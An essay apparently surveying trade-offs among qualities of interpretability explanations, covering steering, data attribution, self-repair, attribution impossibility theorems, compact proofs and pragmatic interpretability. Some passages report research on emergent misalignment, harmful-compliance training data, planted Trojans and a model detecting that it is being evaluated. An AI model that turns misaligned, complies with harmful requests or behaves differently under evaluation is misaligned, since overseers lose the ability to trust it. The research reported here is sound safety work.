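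Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this comparison was unfair to autoencoders because many of the published labels were poor. They matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. Features from several sites steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. The labels mostly predicted the effect of steering, even when the researchers selected features only by what activated them.

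So bad labels probably account for some of the autoencoders' poor performance in AxBench. The improvement is hard to compare directly with the earlier scores, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and favoured common topics, and prompting also did better with their labels. Bad labels don't explain the linear probe's failure, since Wu and colleagues trained it on labelled examples of each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and think it more useful for checking labels than for controlling a model in practice.

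Steering a model towards better reasoning has been less successful. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports tests on 256 problems in which steering changed the length and format of the model's working, with no common pattern of improvement. In tests on a smaller set of problems, stronger steering often changed more answers, but it corrected some and made others wrong.

### Predicting the effects of retraining

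Researchers can sometimes use a direction in activation space to predict what training will do. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes earlier research on "persona vectors", which are directions that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. In that research, the training data's position along such a direction correlated strongly with the change in the model's character. The correlation does not establish whether removing the data would prevent the change. Xiao and Aranguri retrained a model to test this for a different behaviour.

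The model was OLMo 2 7B, whose developers had trained it on 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected. Before this training, the model almost always refused harmful requests. Afterwards it complied about 7 per cent of the time if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri took the model as it was before the training and calculated two differences between average activations:

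v_behaviour = ā(complying answer) − ā(refusing answer)

v_pair = ā(preferred answer) − ā(rejected answer).

They averaged the first over 150 prompts and ranked the training pairs by the cosine similarity between the two. When they removed 30,000 high-ranking pairs and repeated the training, harmful compliance fell by 63 per cent. When they instead swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, it fell by 78 per cent. The method beat a gradient-based ranking and a ranking by a language-model judge, at a tenth of the cost or less.

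The researchers made this successful prediction before the network existed. It covers only one behaviour, because each test required a full round of training. It also shows which data matter but doesn't explain how the trained model comes to comply.

An explanation can accurately predict the effects of steering a model but not those of retraining it. A model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as subtly bad medical advice, may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified ten autoencoder features in GPT-4o that increase or reduce this behaviour. The change in one of them, a "toxic persona" feature, perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study.

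In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open models. They compared models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, and used the labels to select about 30 of the features that had changed most in each. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, whereas training on bad advice never produced them more than 35 per cent of the time.

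But only a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment, and features that changed more during training were no more effective at causing it. Some of the features that caused the most misalignment also failed to correct it when the researchers steered them in the opposite direction.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the effective features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If the features explained how misalignment arises, training on these documents should have produced it, but it did not do so reliably. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Evidently the form or phrasing of the training text mattered as well as its subject, and this was not apparent from the features.

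*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues that researchers should explain the change in behaviour itself. In its example, a medical model learns to recommend delay for urgent symptoms. Comparing the model's features before and after training shows that it uses some concepts about acute symptoms less and concepts about long-term risk more. Tracing the change to training examples identifies conversations that recommend delay, which an engineer could remove. But there is no direct evidence that removing them would help until somebody retrains the model without them.

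### When other components compensate

Even a simple deletion can have a smaller effect than a correct explanation suggests, because other parts of the network can compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it might encourage the network to develop backups.

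*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads by comparing a head's direct contribution to the output with the total effect of ablating it. If a head directly adds 2 points to the score of the right word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5, other components have made up the remaining 1.5. In the models studied, many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, though it was usually incomplete.

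An explanation that attributes 2 points to this head is right about the ordinary run but overestimates the effect of removing the head by a factor of four. To predict what the modified network will do, it would also have to describe how the other components respond when the head is missing. Observing ordinary runs may never reveal this response, because the head is always present in them.

### What a successful intervention proves

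*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* argues for testing explanations by intervention, because changing a feature that really affects behaviour should have predictable effects. But an intervention can have the predicted effect even when the explanation is false.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes how a patch can succeed by creating a route that the model doesn't normally use. In the earlier example of a parasite feature, the patched direction combined a disconnected neuron with a direction that the model normally uses to choose its verb. The second direction can instead be a dormant one, such as a unit that is 0 on every ordinary input but makes the model answer "Paris" if a patch raises it. The patched direction seems to control the answer, although the model never uses it without the patch. Checking whether the dormant unit ever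 varies without intervention would reveal this mistake.

Steering real models can also put them in unusual states. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared steering with copying in the exact final-position activation from a prompt that produces the right behaviour. Copying it once had less than 2 per cent of the effect of intervening at every layer. Successful steering pushed the activations a long way in a direction imposed from outside. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the answer labels, part of the effect stayed with the same literal label. The steering had therefore partly promoted a particular output rather than the task behind it.

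Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of the mechanism. How much it supports a particular explanation depends on how likely the same success would have been if that explanation were false. ROME scored 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at nearly every other layer tested. If we treat these scores roughly as chances of success, a successful edit is at most about 1.03 times as likely if the fact is in layer 6 as if it is somewhere else, so success is almost no evidence that the fact is in layer 6.

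The persona features pass a harder test, in which Vetter and colleagues also steered with features chosen at random from the same lists of most-changed features. In Gemma 2, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06 per cent of the time on average, compared with 4.63 per cent for features selected by their labels. The labels therefore helped predict what steering would do, even though most of the selected features had little effect.

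A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because other parts of the network may compensate for the change (self-repair). Researchers can reduce both kinds of ambiguity by recording in advance what should change and what should stay the same, then making the same intervention in places where the explanation predicts it will fail. For example, to test a claim that layer 6 stores a fact, they would also try the edit at layers 1 and 17.

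## Where the virtues conflict

Making an explanation better in one respect can make it worse in another. "The output equals a" covers all eight cases of the alarm but gets one wrong, because an armed alarm stays silent when everything is shut. "If a is 0, the output is 0" is never wrong, but it covers only the four cases where the alarm is unarmed. The full rule, "a AND (b OR c)", covers all eight cases correctly, but it is longer, with three variables instead of one.

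An explanation that mentions only a can either cover every case with one mistake or cover half the cases with none. Mentioning only b or only c doesn't help, because neither value of either variable is enough to determine the output. An explanation that mentions all three variables can cover every case without a mistake, so coverage and correctness conflict here only because of the limit on length. The conflict between length and the other two qualities is harder to remove, because the output depends on all three variables.

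### Trade-offs in scientific models

The biologist Richard Levins made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He held that a model cannot maximise generality, realism and precision at once, so biologists have to give something up. A fisheries model might predict one stock of fish accurately but not apply to others. A pair of simple equations for predators and prey is general and gives exact numbers, but leaves out most of what happens to real animals. Levins preferred a third strategy, in which a general and realistic model predicts only whether a quantity will rise or fall.

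His reasons were practical. A model that included everything would have too many parameters to measure and equations too hard to solve, and nobody could make sense of the solutions. The first two reasons hardly apply to neural networks, because researchers can read every weight and run the network to get its answers. The third applies fully, because nobody can reason with a complete list of weights and multiplications, even though it is realistic and precise.

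Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, distinguish three kinds of trade-off between two qualities. In a strict trade-off, raising one quality always lowers the other. In an increase trade-off, the two cannot both rise at once, though one might rise while the other stays the same. In a Levins trade-off, the two cannot both be at their maximum, which still leaves room to improve both.

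They apply these distinctions to precision and generality. Suppose a researcher claims that networks of some kind give the right answer a probability between 0.5 and 1, then narrows the range to between 0.7 and 0.8. The narrower claim fits fewer possible networks. It may still fit every network built so far, if they all give about 0.75, but it can't fit more of them than the wider claim did.

This trade-off applies to narrowing a single claim, but replacing one explanation with another can sometimes improve on both counts. For example, changing a feature's label from "days of the week" to "days of the weekend" removed 100 false alarms and added no missed cases, because the first label was a worse description of the feature.

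Ylikoski and Kuorikoski also found conflicts among their five dimensions. A more precise explanation tends to be more sensitive to background conditions. The yellow rule might explain why the classifier answered "banana" in any lighting, but an explanation of the exact score of 0.8 would probably fail if the lighting changed slightly. Factual accuracy can also conflict with cognitive salience, since the rule's sharp boundary at "mostly yellow" is false but easy to use. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys mathematical definitions of these qualities in machine learning and describes the same tension between faithfulness and ease of understanding.

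The first conflict is less serious than it looks, because a researcher can give a robust explanation of the label and a fragile one of the score, as long as she says which is which.

### When scores have to add up

Attribution methods such as SHAP give each feature a single score, and users like the fact that the scores add up. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this property can make the scores useless for what-if questions about small changes. They call a method complete if its scores Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on satisfy

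Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … = f(x) − E f(X),

where f(x) is the model's output for the person in question and E f(X) is its average output over a chosen set of comparison cases, the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a feature's influence along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

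Suppose two loan models score applicants by income alone, and the baseline is an applicant who earns £20,000. Model A gives that applicant 0 points and adds half a point for every extra £1,000. Model B also gives 0 points at £20,000, but its score rises steadily to 12 at £38,000 and then falls by one point for every further £1,000. An applicant on £40,000 gets 10 points from either model, so completeness requires an explanation to attribute 10 points to income in both cases. Yet a £1,000 pay rise would raise her score by half a point under A and lower it by one point under B.

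Such pairs always exist under the theorem's two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its actual value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must include ones that follow any chosen behaviour inside that range and are made of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks include such models. Then for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model has both.

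It follows that a user who sees only the score cannot reliably tell two behaviours apart. If sensitivity and specificity are her worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour when it is present, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so in the worst case the score is no better than a coin.

The theorem does not cover simple linear models, for which these scores work well. It also concerns the worst case, and the scores might work better on a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at averages too. For one very simple family of curves, they prove that the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the effects of these changes about as well as guessing.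 Simpler methods, such as the gradient (the slope of the output at the input), could do better on tables of data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

Brevity alone does not explain SHAP's failure, because the gradient also gives one number per feature and is provably reliable for small enough changes. The gradient describes only what happens near the actual input. SHAP's score has to account for the whole difference from the baseline, and a single number can't do that and also describe the slope. A user who wants to know the effect of a pay rise can avoid the conflict by entering the higher income and reading the new output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying.

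*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that attributions to single features fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a result about complex functions, but that is too narrow, since two straight lines were enough for Model B. It also proposes scoring groups of features. This can help with the alarm, because when the door and the window are both open, only closing both silences it, and a score for "door and window" can express this.

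### Smoothing an explanation

Researchers often make an unstable attribution more robust by averaging it. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that this smoothing can make an explanation less faithful as it becomes more robust, and they test the claim on six explanation methods and four network designs. They argue that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so the explanations of a robust model are robust without smoothing. The trade-off between robustness and faithfulness therefore matters for models that are not robust.

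The trade-off is easy to calculate for Ana and Ben, whose lender scores them by the higher of their two incomes. Ana earns £30,100, and Ben earns £30,000 until he gets a £200 rise. The table shows how their attributions change when we average over normally distributed noise added separately to each income.

| Typical size of the noise | Ana and Ben before the rise | Ana and Ben after the rise | Change in the attribution |
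|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 | 1.41 |
| £50 | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.08, 0.92 | 1.19 |
| £100 | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.76 | 0.74 |
| £1,000 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.08 |

More noise makes the attribution steadier but less accurate. If Ana earned £10 more before Ben's rise, the score would go up by £10. The first row implies this increase, but the last row implies an increase of only £5.30.

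Smoothing also changes which question is being answered. If the lender's records of each income are typically wrong by about £1,000, nobody knows who earns more, and 0.53 is the correct average share of a small rise in Ana's income that would count. It is a poor answer only for someone who knows both incomes exactly.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), however, gives a reason to think that making an explanation vary less between nearby inputs may also make it more faithful. Infidelity is how badly an explanation predicts the change in the output when the input changes, and robust infidelity is the worst infidelity within a small distance of the input. If an explanation varies much more than the model does, the difference between their sensitivities sets a lower bound on its robust infidelity, so the explanation must be unfaithful somewhere nearby.

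These results are compatible. Some methods add variation of their own, for instance because they sample only a few altered inputs, and removing it should improve both virtues. Any further smoothing removes variation that comes from the model. Ana and Ben's attributions contained no variation added by the method, so even a little smoothing made them worse.

The point at which stability starts to reduce faithfulness depends partly on how faithfulness is measured. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested a method for stabilising attributions and found that it slightly lowered the faithfulness of some of them on the usual measures, but raised it considerably on measures that allow for noise. The paper suggests that the original attributions had scored well by fitting quirks of the model that disappear under small changes. Lee and colleagues expect robustness to lead towards faithfulness, but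 they also concede that the stability of an interpretation may vary with the measure of faithfulness.

Making a model more robust doesn't guarantee more faithful explanations either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies training methods that use explanations, and looks at another kind of robustness, which is whether a model still works when a misleading cue from its training data changes. One method improved this robustness and made the models rely more on the foreground of the picture, but the explanations of those models became less faithful. Other methods sometimes improved faithfulness, but less consistently than they improved plausibility.

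### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into proofs to measure what is lost by making them shorter. They trained 151 tiny transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a model, and the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic steps needed to check it.

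The longest proof runs the model on all of the nearly 17 million possible inputs and needs no explanation of how it works. The shorter proofs rely on the explanation that the models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. They set the parts of the model that the explanation doesn't cover to whatever values would harm performance most, which is a pessimistic version of ablation.

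| Proof | Arithmetic steps | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Treat the model's three pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

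The second proof needs about four million times fewer steps than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It needs fewer steps because a model that is right about certain simple lists, with at most three different numbers, must also be right about the more varied lists built from them. But a further sixteenfold reduction in steps lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

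But half of the guarantee in the third row comes from better arithmetic, which needs almost no extra steps. Suppose one part of a model contributes 5 points for small numbers and 1 for large ones, while another contributes 1 and 5. The total is always 6, but adding the two worst cases gives only 2, which is too low because they cannot happen together. The cruder proof makes this kind of mistake, and the better one avoids it by first moving the predictable part of one quantity into the other, which would recover the full 6 in this example.

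Greater faithfulness also improves the trade-off between a proof's length and the quality of its guarantee. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This assumption is closer to the truth in some of the 151 models than in others, and where it was closer, proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees. The link was moderate even for the type of proof that showed it most clearly, where it accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantees.

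These guarantees probably make the conflict look worse than it is for ordinary users. If a model is right 99.9 per cent of the time but the guarantee is only 70 per cent, the gap comes mostly from the worst-case assumptions needed in the proof about the unexplained parts. Someone who used the same short explanation to predict the model's answers would do much better than 70 per cent, because the errors rarely combine in the worst possible way.

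To guarantee that the small errors in an explanation don't combine into a large one, a researcher would need to know why they don't. Gross and colleagues could approximate the attention scores as a whole with only a small error. When they instead approximated each of the matrices behind the scores and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the possible error grew by orders of magnitude and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why small errors don't add up. If so, short explanations of large networks may never yield strong guarantees, however faithful they are on average. They tested only one-layer models on a toy task, so this remains a conjecture.

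Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations from any source, and cite Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), who also use such proofs. A single proof tests several virtues at once, because a vague explanation gives a weak guarantee and a long explanation gives a long proof.

### Covering more inputs

An explanation can fail on some inputs and be exactly right on others, and a researcher can raise its score by limiting what it covers. The alarm allows an exact calculation. Explaining Network 2 in terms of h, "door or window open", gave the right prediction for 40 of 64 swaps when the swap replaced both hidden units. If we drop cases one at a time, always keeping the best set of each size, we get:

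| Cases covered | Swaps predicted correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 of 64 | 63% |
| 7 | 32 of 49 | 65% |
| 6 | 26 of 36 | 72% |
| 5 | 22 of 25 | 88% |
| 4 | 16 of 16 | 100% |

One of the best sets of four consists of the cases with the alarm armed. The explanation's perfect score there is less impressive than it looks, because restricting the explanation to these cases removed the ones that could have refuted it. Replacing both hidden units makes the network repeat its output for the source, and the explanation predicts the same output when the alarm is armed in both cases.

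*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used this kind of restriction on a language task. It linked any two of 1,000 examples if swaps in both directions gave the predicted outputs, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap is enough to exclude an example. They instead set a required level of faithfulness and ask how many inputs an explanation can cover at that level.

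The first task was to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, using a version of GPT-2 small trained to do it perfectly. The early layers hold the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 only the total remains. In the layers between, no single account fits every input. For example, the claim that the network has added X and Y but not yet Z is true for only some inputs.

One explanation is always perfectly faithful, namely that the layer contains whatever determines the total. It is also empty, because it says nothing about how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues therefore define the strength of an explanation as

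strength = 1 − (inputs left to the empty explanation) / (all inputs).

They then let different explanations cover different inputs. A program finds the largest group of inputs on which some explanation is faithful enough, sets that group aside, and repeats the search on the rest. On a second task, with 64 logical formulas, no single explanation in the comparisons they highlight covered more than half of the inputs at 100 per cent faithfulness. Combining two explanations raised coverage to 75 per cent in one case and 88 per cent in another. When they required only 80 per cent faithfulness, each explanation covered all the inputs by itself, so combining them no longer helped.

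The improvement requires a longer explanation, because the combined version contains two algorithms and must also specify which inputs each one applies to. If a short rule can specify this, such as "one method for small numbers and another for large ones", the extra length is modest. But the program produces groups of inputs, not rules, and a reader can't work out from a list of 56 formulas what the network would do with a new one. The search also checks only swaps between inputs in the same group, as our calculation for the armed alarm did.

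### Conflicts that come from not knowing

Some conflicts exist only because the explainer doesn't know enough. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to make simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. They then asked each model what change to the input would reverse its prediction. A good answer is valid, meaning the change does reverse the prediction, and minimal, meaning no smaller change would. Each dataset contained every possible input (between 1,600 and 1,936), so the researchers could collect all of a model's predictions and look up the smallest change that worked.

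Without further instructions, the models' answers were nearly always valid but far too large. OpenAI's o3 was always valid on all three datasets, but on house prices it overshot by an average of 42 per cent of the possible range. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it often gave the largest house in the data, with the maximum number of floors, bathrooms and bedrooms. This answer is true but gives the user almost no information about where o3's prediction changes.

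When asked for the smallest change, the models often suggested changes that were too small. On the income data, average validity fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The valid answers were now close to the boundary, but only 15 per cent of answers across all models and datasets were exactly minimal. No model exceeded 32 per cent on any dataset. Rewording the request and measuring distance in other ways made little difference.

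Validity and minimality do not conflict in principle. Mayne and colleagues define the minimal answer as the closest valid one, so their tables contained an answer to every question that was both valid and minimal. The conflict arises because the models predict their own behaviour poorly. Suppose a lender's model approves loans from £45,000, but the person explaining it can only guess the threshold, and the guess is equally likely to fall anywhere from £35,000 to £55,000. That person can add a safety margin to the guess.

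| Margin added to the guess | Valid answers | Average excess when valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | £5,000 |
| £5,000 | 75% | £7,500 |
| £10,000 | 100% | £10,000 |

As long as her guesses stay this poor, she can gain validity only by giving up some minimality. If she tested a few incomes on the model, she could improve both. The language models in the study had to answer without testing anything, and this trade-off would not apply to a tool that could query the model.

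### Explanations that nothing else beats

One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Removing all dominated explanations leaves a set called the Pareto frontier, in which any gain in one virtue means a loss in another. For the alarm, suppose we prefer explanations that mention fewer variables, cover more cases and give a higher share of right answers.

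| Explanation | Variables | Cases covered | Right answers | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output is always 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 of 8 | Yes |
| The output equals a | 1 | 8 | 7 of 8 | Yes |
| If a is 0, the output is 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| The output is a AND b | 2 | 8 | 7 of 8 | No |
| It is 0 if a is 0, and 1 if a and b are both 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| The output is a AND (b OR c) | 3 | 8 | 8 of 8 | Yes |

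We can discard "a AND b" without deciding which virtue matters most, because "the output equals a" does as well with one fewer variable. We can't rank the other five explanations from the frontier alone.

A large network has too many candidate explanations to list. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses a search method from reinforcement learning to approximate the frontier between accuracy and ease of understanding, and lets the user choose how much of one to give up for the other. Earlier work could guarantee, with a stated statistical confidence, that no other candidate was better than the explanations it found. The new search is faster, but its guarantee is local, covering only similar explanations, so it may miss a better one of a quite different kind.

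Frontiers also make comparisons between methods fairer. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) recommends judging a method across the whole range from the simplest explanations to the most complete. One method might give the best three-line explanations and another the best three-page ones, and a test at only one length would miss this. The paper also repeats a warning that human raters tend to favour simple explanations, so a comparison that relies on their ratings alone will be biased towards simplicity.

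Which explanations are on the frontier depends on which virtues we count. Among Gross and colleagues' proofs, the one that simplifies the attention scores takes more steps than the proof two rows above it in the table and guarantees less, so it is dominated if we count only length and strength. But it leaves about half as many quantities unexplained, so a researcher who wants to understand the model, and not just get a guarantee, has a reason to keep it.

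The cases a person cares about can also change the frontier. Suppose the alarm's owner has painted her window shut, so c is always 0 and only four cases can arise. "The output equals a" is wrong about one of them, because an armed alarm stays silent while the door is shut, but "a AND b" is right about all four. The full rule is also right about all four, but it includes the window, which she can't open.

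## Which virtue to put first for which purpose

After discarding dominated explanations, we still have to choose among the rest, and writers on explanation disagree about how. Some insist that faithfulness comes first, some weigh many virtues together, some let the purpose decide, some look at practical results, and some accept partly false explanations if they help people understand.

### Faithfulness as a minimum

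The strictest view is that an explanation's other qualities don't count until it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge who acts on a plausible but unfaithful explanation supports this view. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, accepts that an explanation can be true without being understandable and vice versa, but holds that explanations written for the public must rest on an accurate account of the mechanism.

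By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, a mechanistic explanation is valid only if it concerns the network itself, refers to things that exist inside it, describes an unbroken chain of causes, and makes predictions that could fail. So the explanation of Network 2 in terms of h, "door or window open", is invalid, because that network has no such unit.

Yet the same explanation correctly answers every question about Network 2's inputs. It gives the right answer to someone who only wants to know whether opening the window will set off the alarm, so this minimum is too strict for her. The minimum is also hard to quantify, because a circuit's faithfulness score can vary so much with the ablation method.

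A minimum that depends on the question is easier to defend. An explanation should match the network wherever its user plans to change something. It has to get the outputs right for a user who will change only the inputs, and must also be right about the hidden units if she will edit one of them.

### Weighing many virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework takes its virtues from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science.

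| Account | Virtues |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | Accuracy (the explanation makes the observed data probable), precision, and plausibility given what people already know |
| Thomas Kuhn's | Accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when they wrote the explanation) |
| David Deutsch's, which builds on Karl Popper's | Falsifiability, and being hard to vary |
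| Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's | Appeal to general laws |

They also divide some of these virtues further. One component of accuracy is co-explanation, which is how much better an explanation E accounts for several observations together than for each one separately:

co-explanation = log [P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)].

Suppose a feature activates on both "Saturday" and "Sunday". If the activations were expected independently, each with probability ½, the pair had probability ¼. This equals the product of the individual probabilities, so the co-explanation is log 1, or 0. If the feature was instead expected to respond to either the whole weekend or none of it, with equal chances, each activation still had probability ½, but so did the pair. This is twice the product of the individual probabilities, so the co-explanation is log 2.

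A high score can mislead, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an analysis by Wojtowicz and DeDeo, who found that conspiracy theories are often unusually co-explanatory because they connect unrelated facts through hidden events. This is one reason to value simplicity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank among the three most important virtues, along with fruitfulness and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

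log(accuracy) − complexity.

To apply this formula to the alarm, suppose each explanation gives its predicted output a probability of 0.99, and each variable it mentions adds 1 to its complexity. The full rule, "a AND (b OR c)", is right about all eight cases and scores −0.08 − 3 = −3.08. "The output equals a" is wrong about one case and scores −4.68 − 1 = −5.68. If each variable adds 3 instead, the full rule scores −9.08 and the shorter one −7.68, so the ranking reverses. We therefore have to decide how to measure complexity before we can use the formula to choose between them.

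Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to measure the length of an explanation rather than count the things it mentions. Picking out one active feature takes 14 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 features and 16 bits in a dictionary of 65,536. The count of active features is 1 in both cases, so it does not reflect the extra bits the larger dictionary requires.

Their rubric gives a method one of three grades for each virtue, according to what the method rewards. For fruitfulness, a method gets the top grade if it tests explanations on new cases chosen to break them, the middle grade if it tests them on new data of the same kind, and the lowest if it holds no data back. They apply the rubric to four methods.

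| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar inputs or activations | Testable, and as simple as the researcher likes | Gives no causes, and may predict unusual cases badly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Accurate and fairly simple, tested on new data | Some features barely affect the output, and researchers enlarge dictionaries without clear justification |
| Circuits | Testable by intervention, faithful | Researchers usually study each task separately and rarely find general laws |
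| Compact proofs | Reward precision, accuracy and simplicity together | Nobody knows how to scale them to much larger models |

Counting an explanation's virtues isn't enough to assess it. A complete record of a network's calculations, for example, meets all four conditions for validity and is as accurate and precise as an explanation can be. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge it a poor explanation, mainly because it doesn't compress anything.

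The rubric is more useful to someone designing a method than to someone choosing between two explanations. An engineer with two rival circuit explanations of the same fault gains little from learning that circuits as a class do badly on general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow researchers with different aims to weigh the virtues differently, so she must still work out which virtues her aim requires.

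### Letting the purpose decide

González Barman starts from the aim, which is why he asks for robustness in the steering-shaft case and accuracy in the convention-centre case. Yao takes a similar approach to AI and sorts explanations by what their users could change:

- Diagnostic explanations identify what in a trained model produced a particular output, so that a developer can change it.
- Expectation explanations describe a model's general regularities, which a developer can influence through its architecture.
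- Explication explanations help a particular person understand an output, and someone can improve them by changing how they present the information.
- Role explanations concern whether a model should be doing a job at all, which an organisation or a regulator can change.

Yao compares diagnostic tools to an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators need the recording, but they also examine the crew, maintenance and operating procedures.

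Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that explanations made for one purpose at a time don't together provide an understanding of the whole system. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, and a saliency map that highlighted the label would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found the explanation in neurons inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner.

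A single photograph of a labelled apple would have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to take it. Someone who knows about the neurons can more easily think of that test and many others like it. This is a good argument for studying a model's general organisation, but it doesn't refute the view that the purpose should decide which virtue comes first, because finding failures that nobody has listed is also a purpose, one that involves an unusually wide range of what-if questions.

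### Judging by practical results

Stephen Casper's *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) starts from the observation that a large amount of interpretability research has led to few engineering applications. He argues that if the research is supposed to help make AI safe, its tools should be more helpful on real problems. In an interview with Filan (2023), he discussed a benchmark he helped develop, which tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans. A Trojan is a hidden rule that someone has planted in a network, such as "misclassify any image that contains this sticker". Since the researchers know what they planted, a tool can't pass by producing explanations that merely look convincing.

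In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes moving in the same direction, from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it can measure on proxy tasks, which stand in for the safety problems it ultimately wants to solve. The team advises researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting or probing, and to develop new ones only when those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this with Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being evaluated, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

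*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* replies that this approach is "quietly broken" because it keeps the tools of interpretability but judges them by a chosen downstream metric. Editing experiments on GPT-J show how that can go wrong. Edits succeeded at almost any layer, regardless of where causal tracing had located the fact. Practical results are good evidence that a tool works but weaker evidence that its accompanying explanation is correct.

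The choice of practical task also matters. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. On their own, they were right 55.5 per cent of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, they were right 53.9 per cent of the time, mostly because they kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another study, recruiters did worse with a more accurate system, apparently because they put in less effort. Testing either system alone would have suggested a large improvement, so a practical test should include the people who will use the system.

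### Explanations that are partly false

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks a brief explanation that predicts a network's decisions well is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, even if the explanation misdescribes the underlying calculation. Similarly, when a council limits the height of new buildings, residents want to know its main reasons, not the state of each councillor's brain during the vote.

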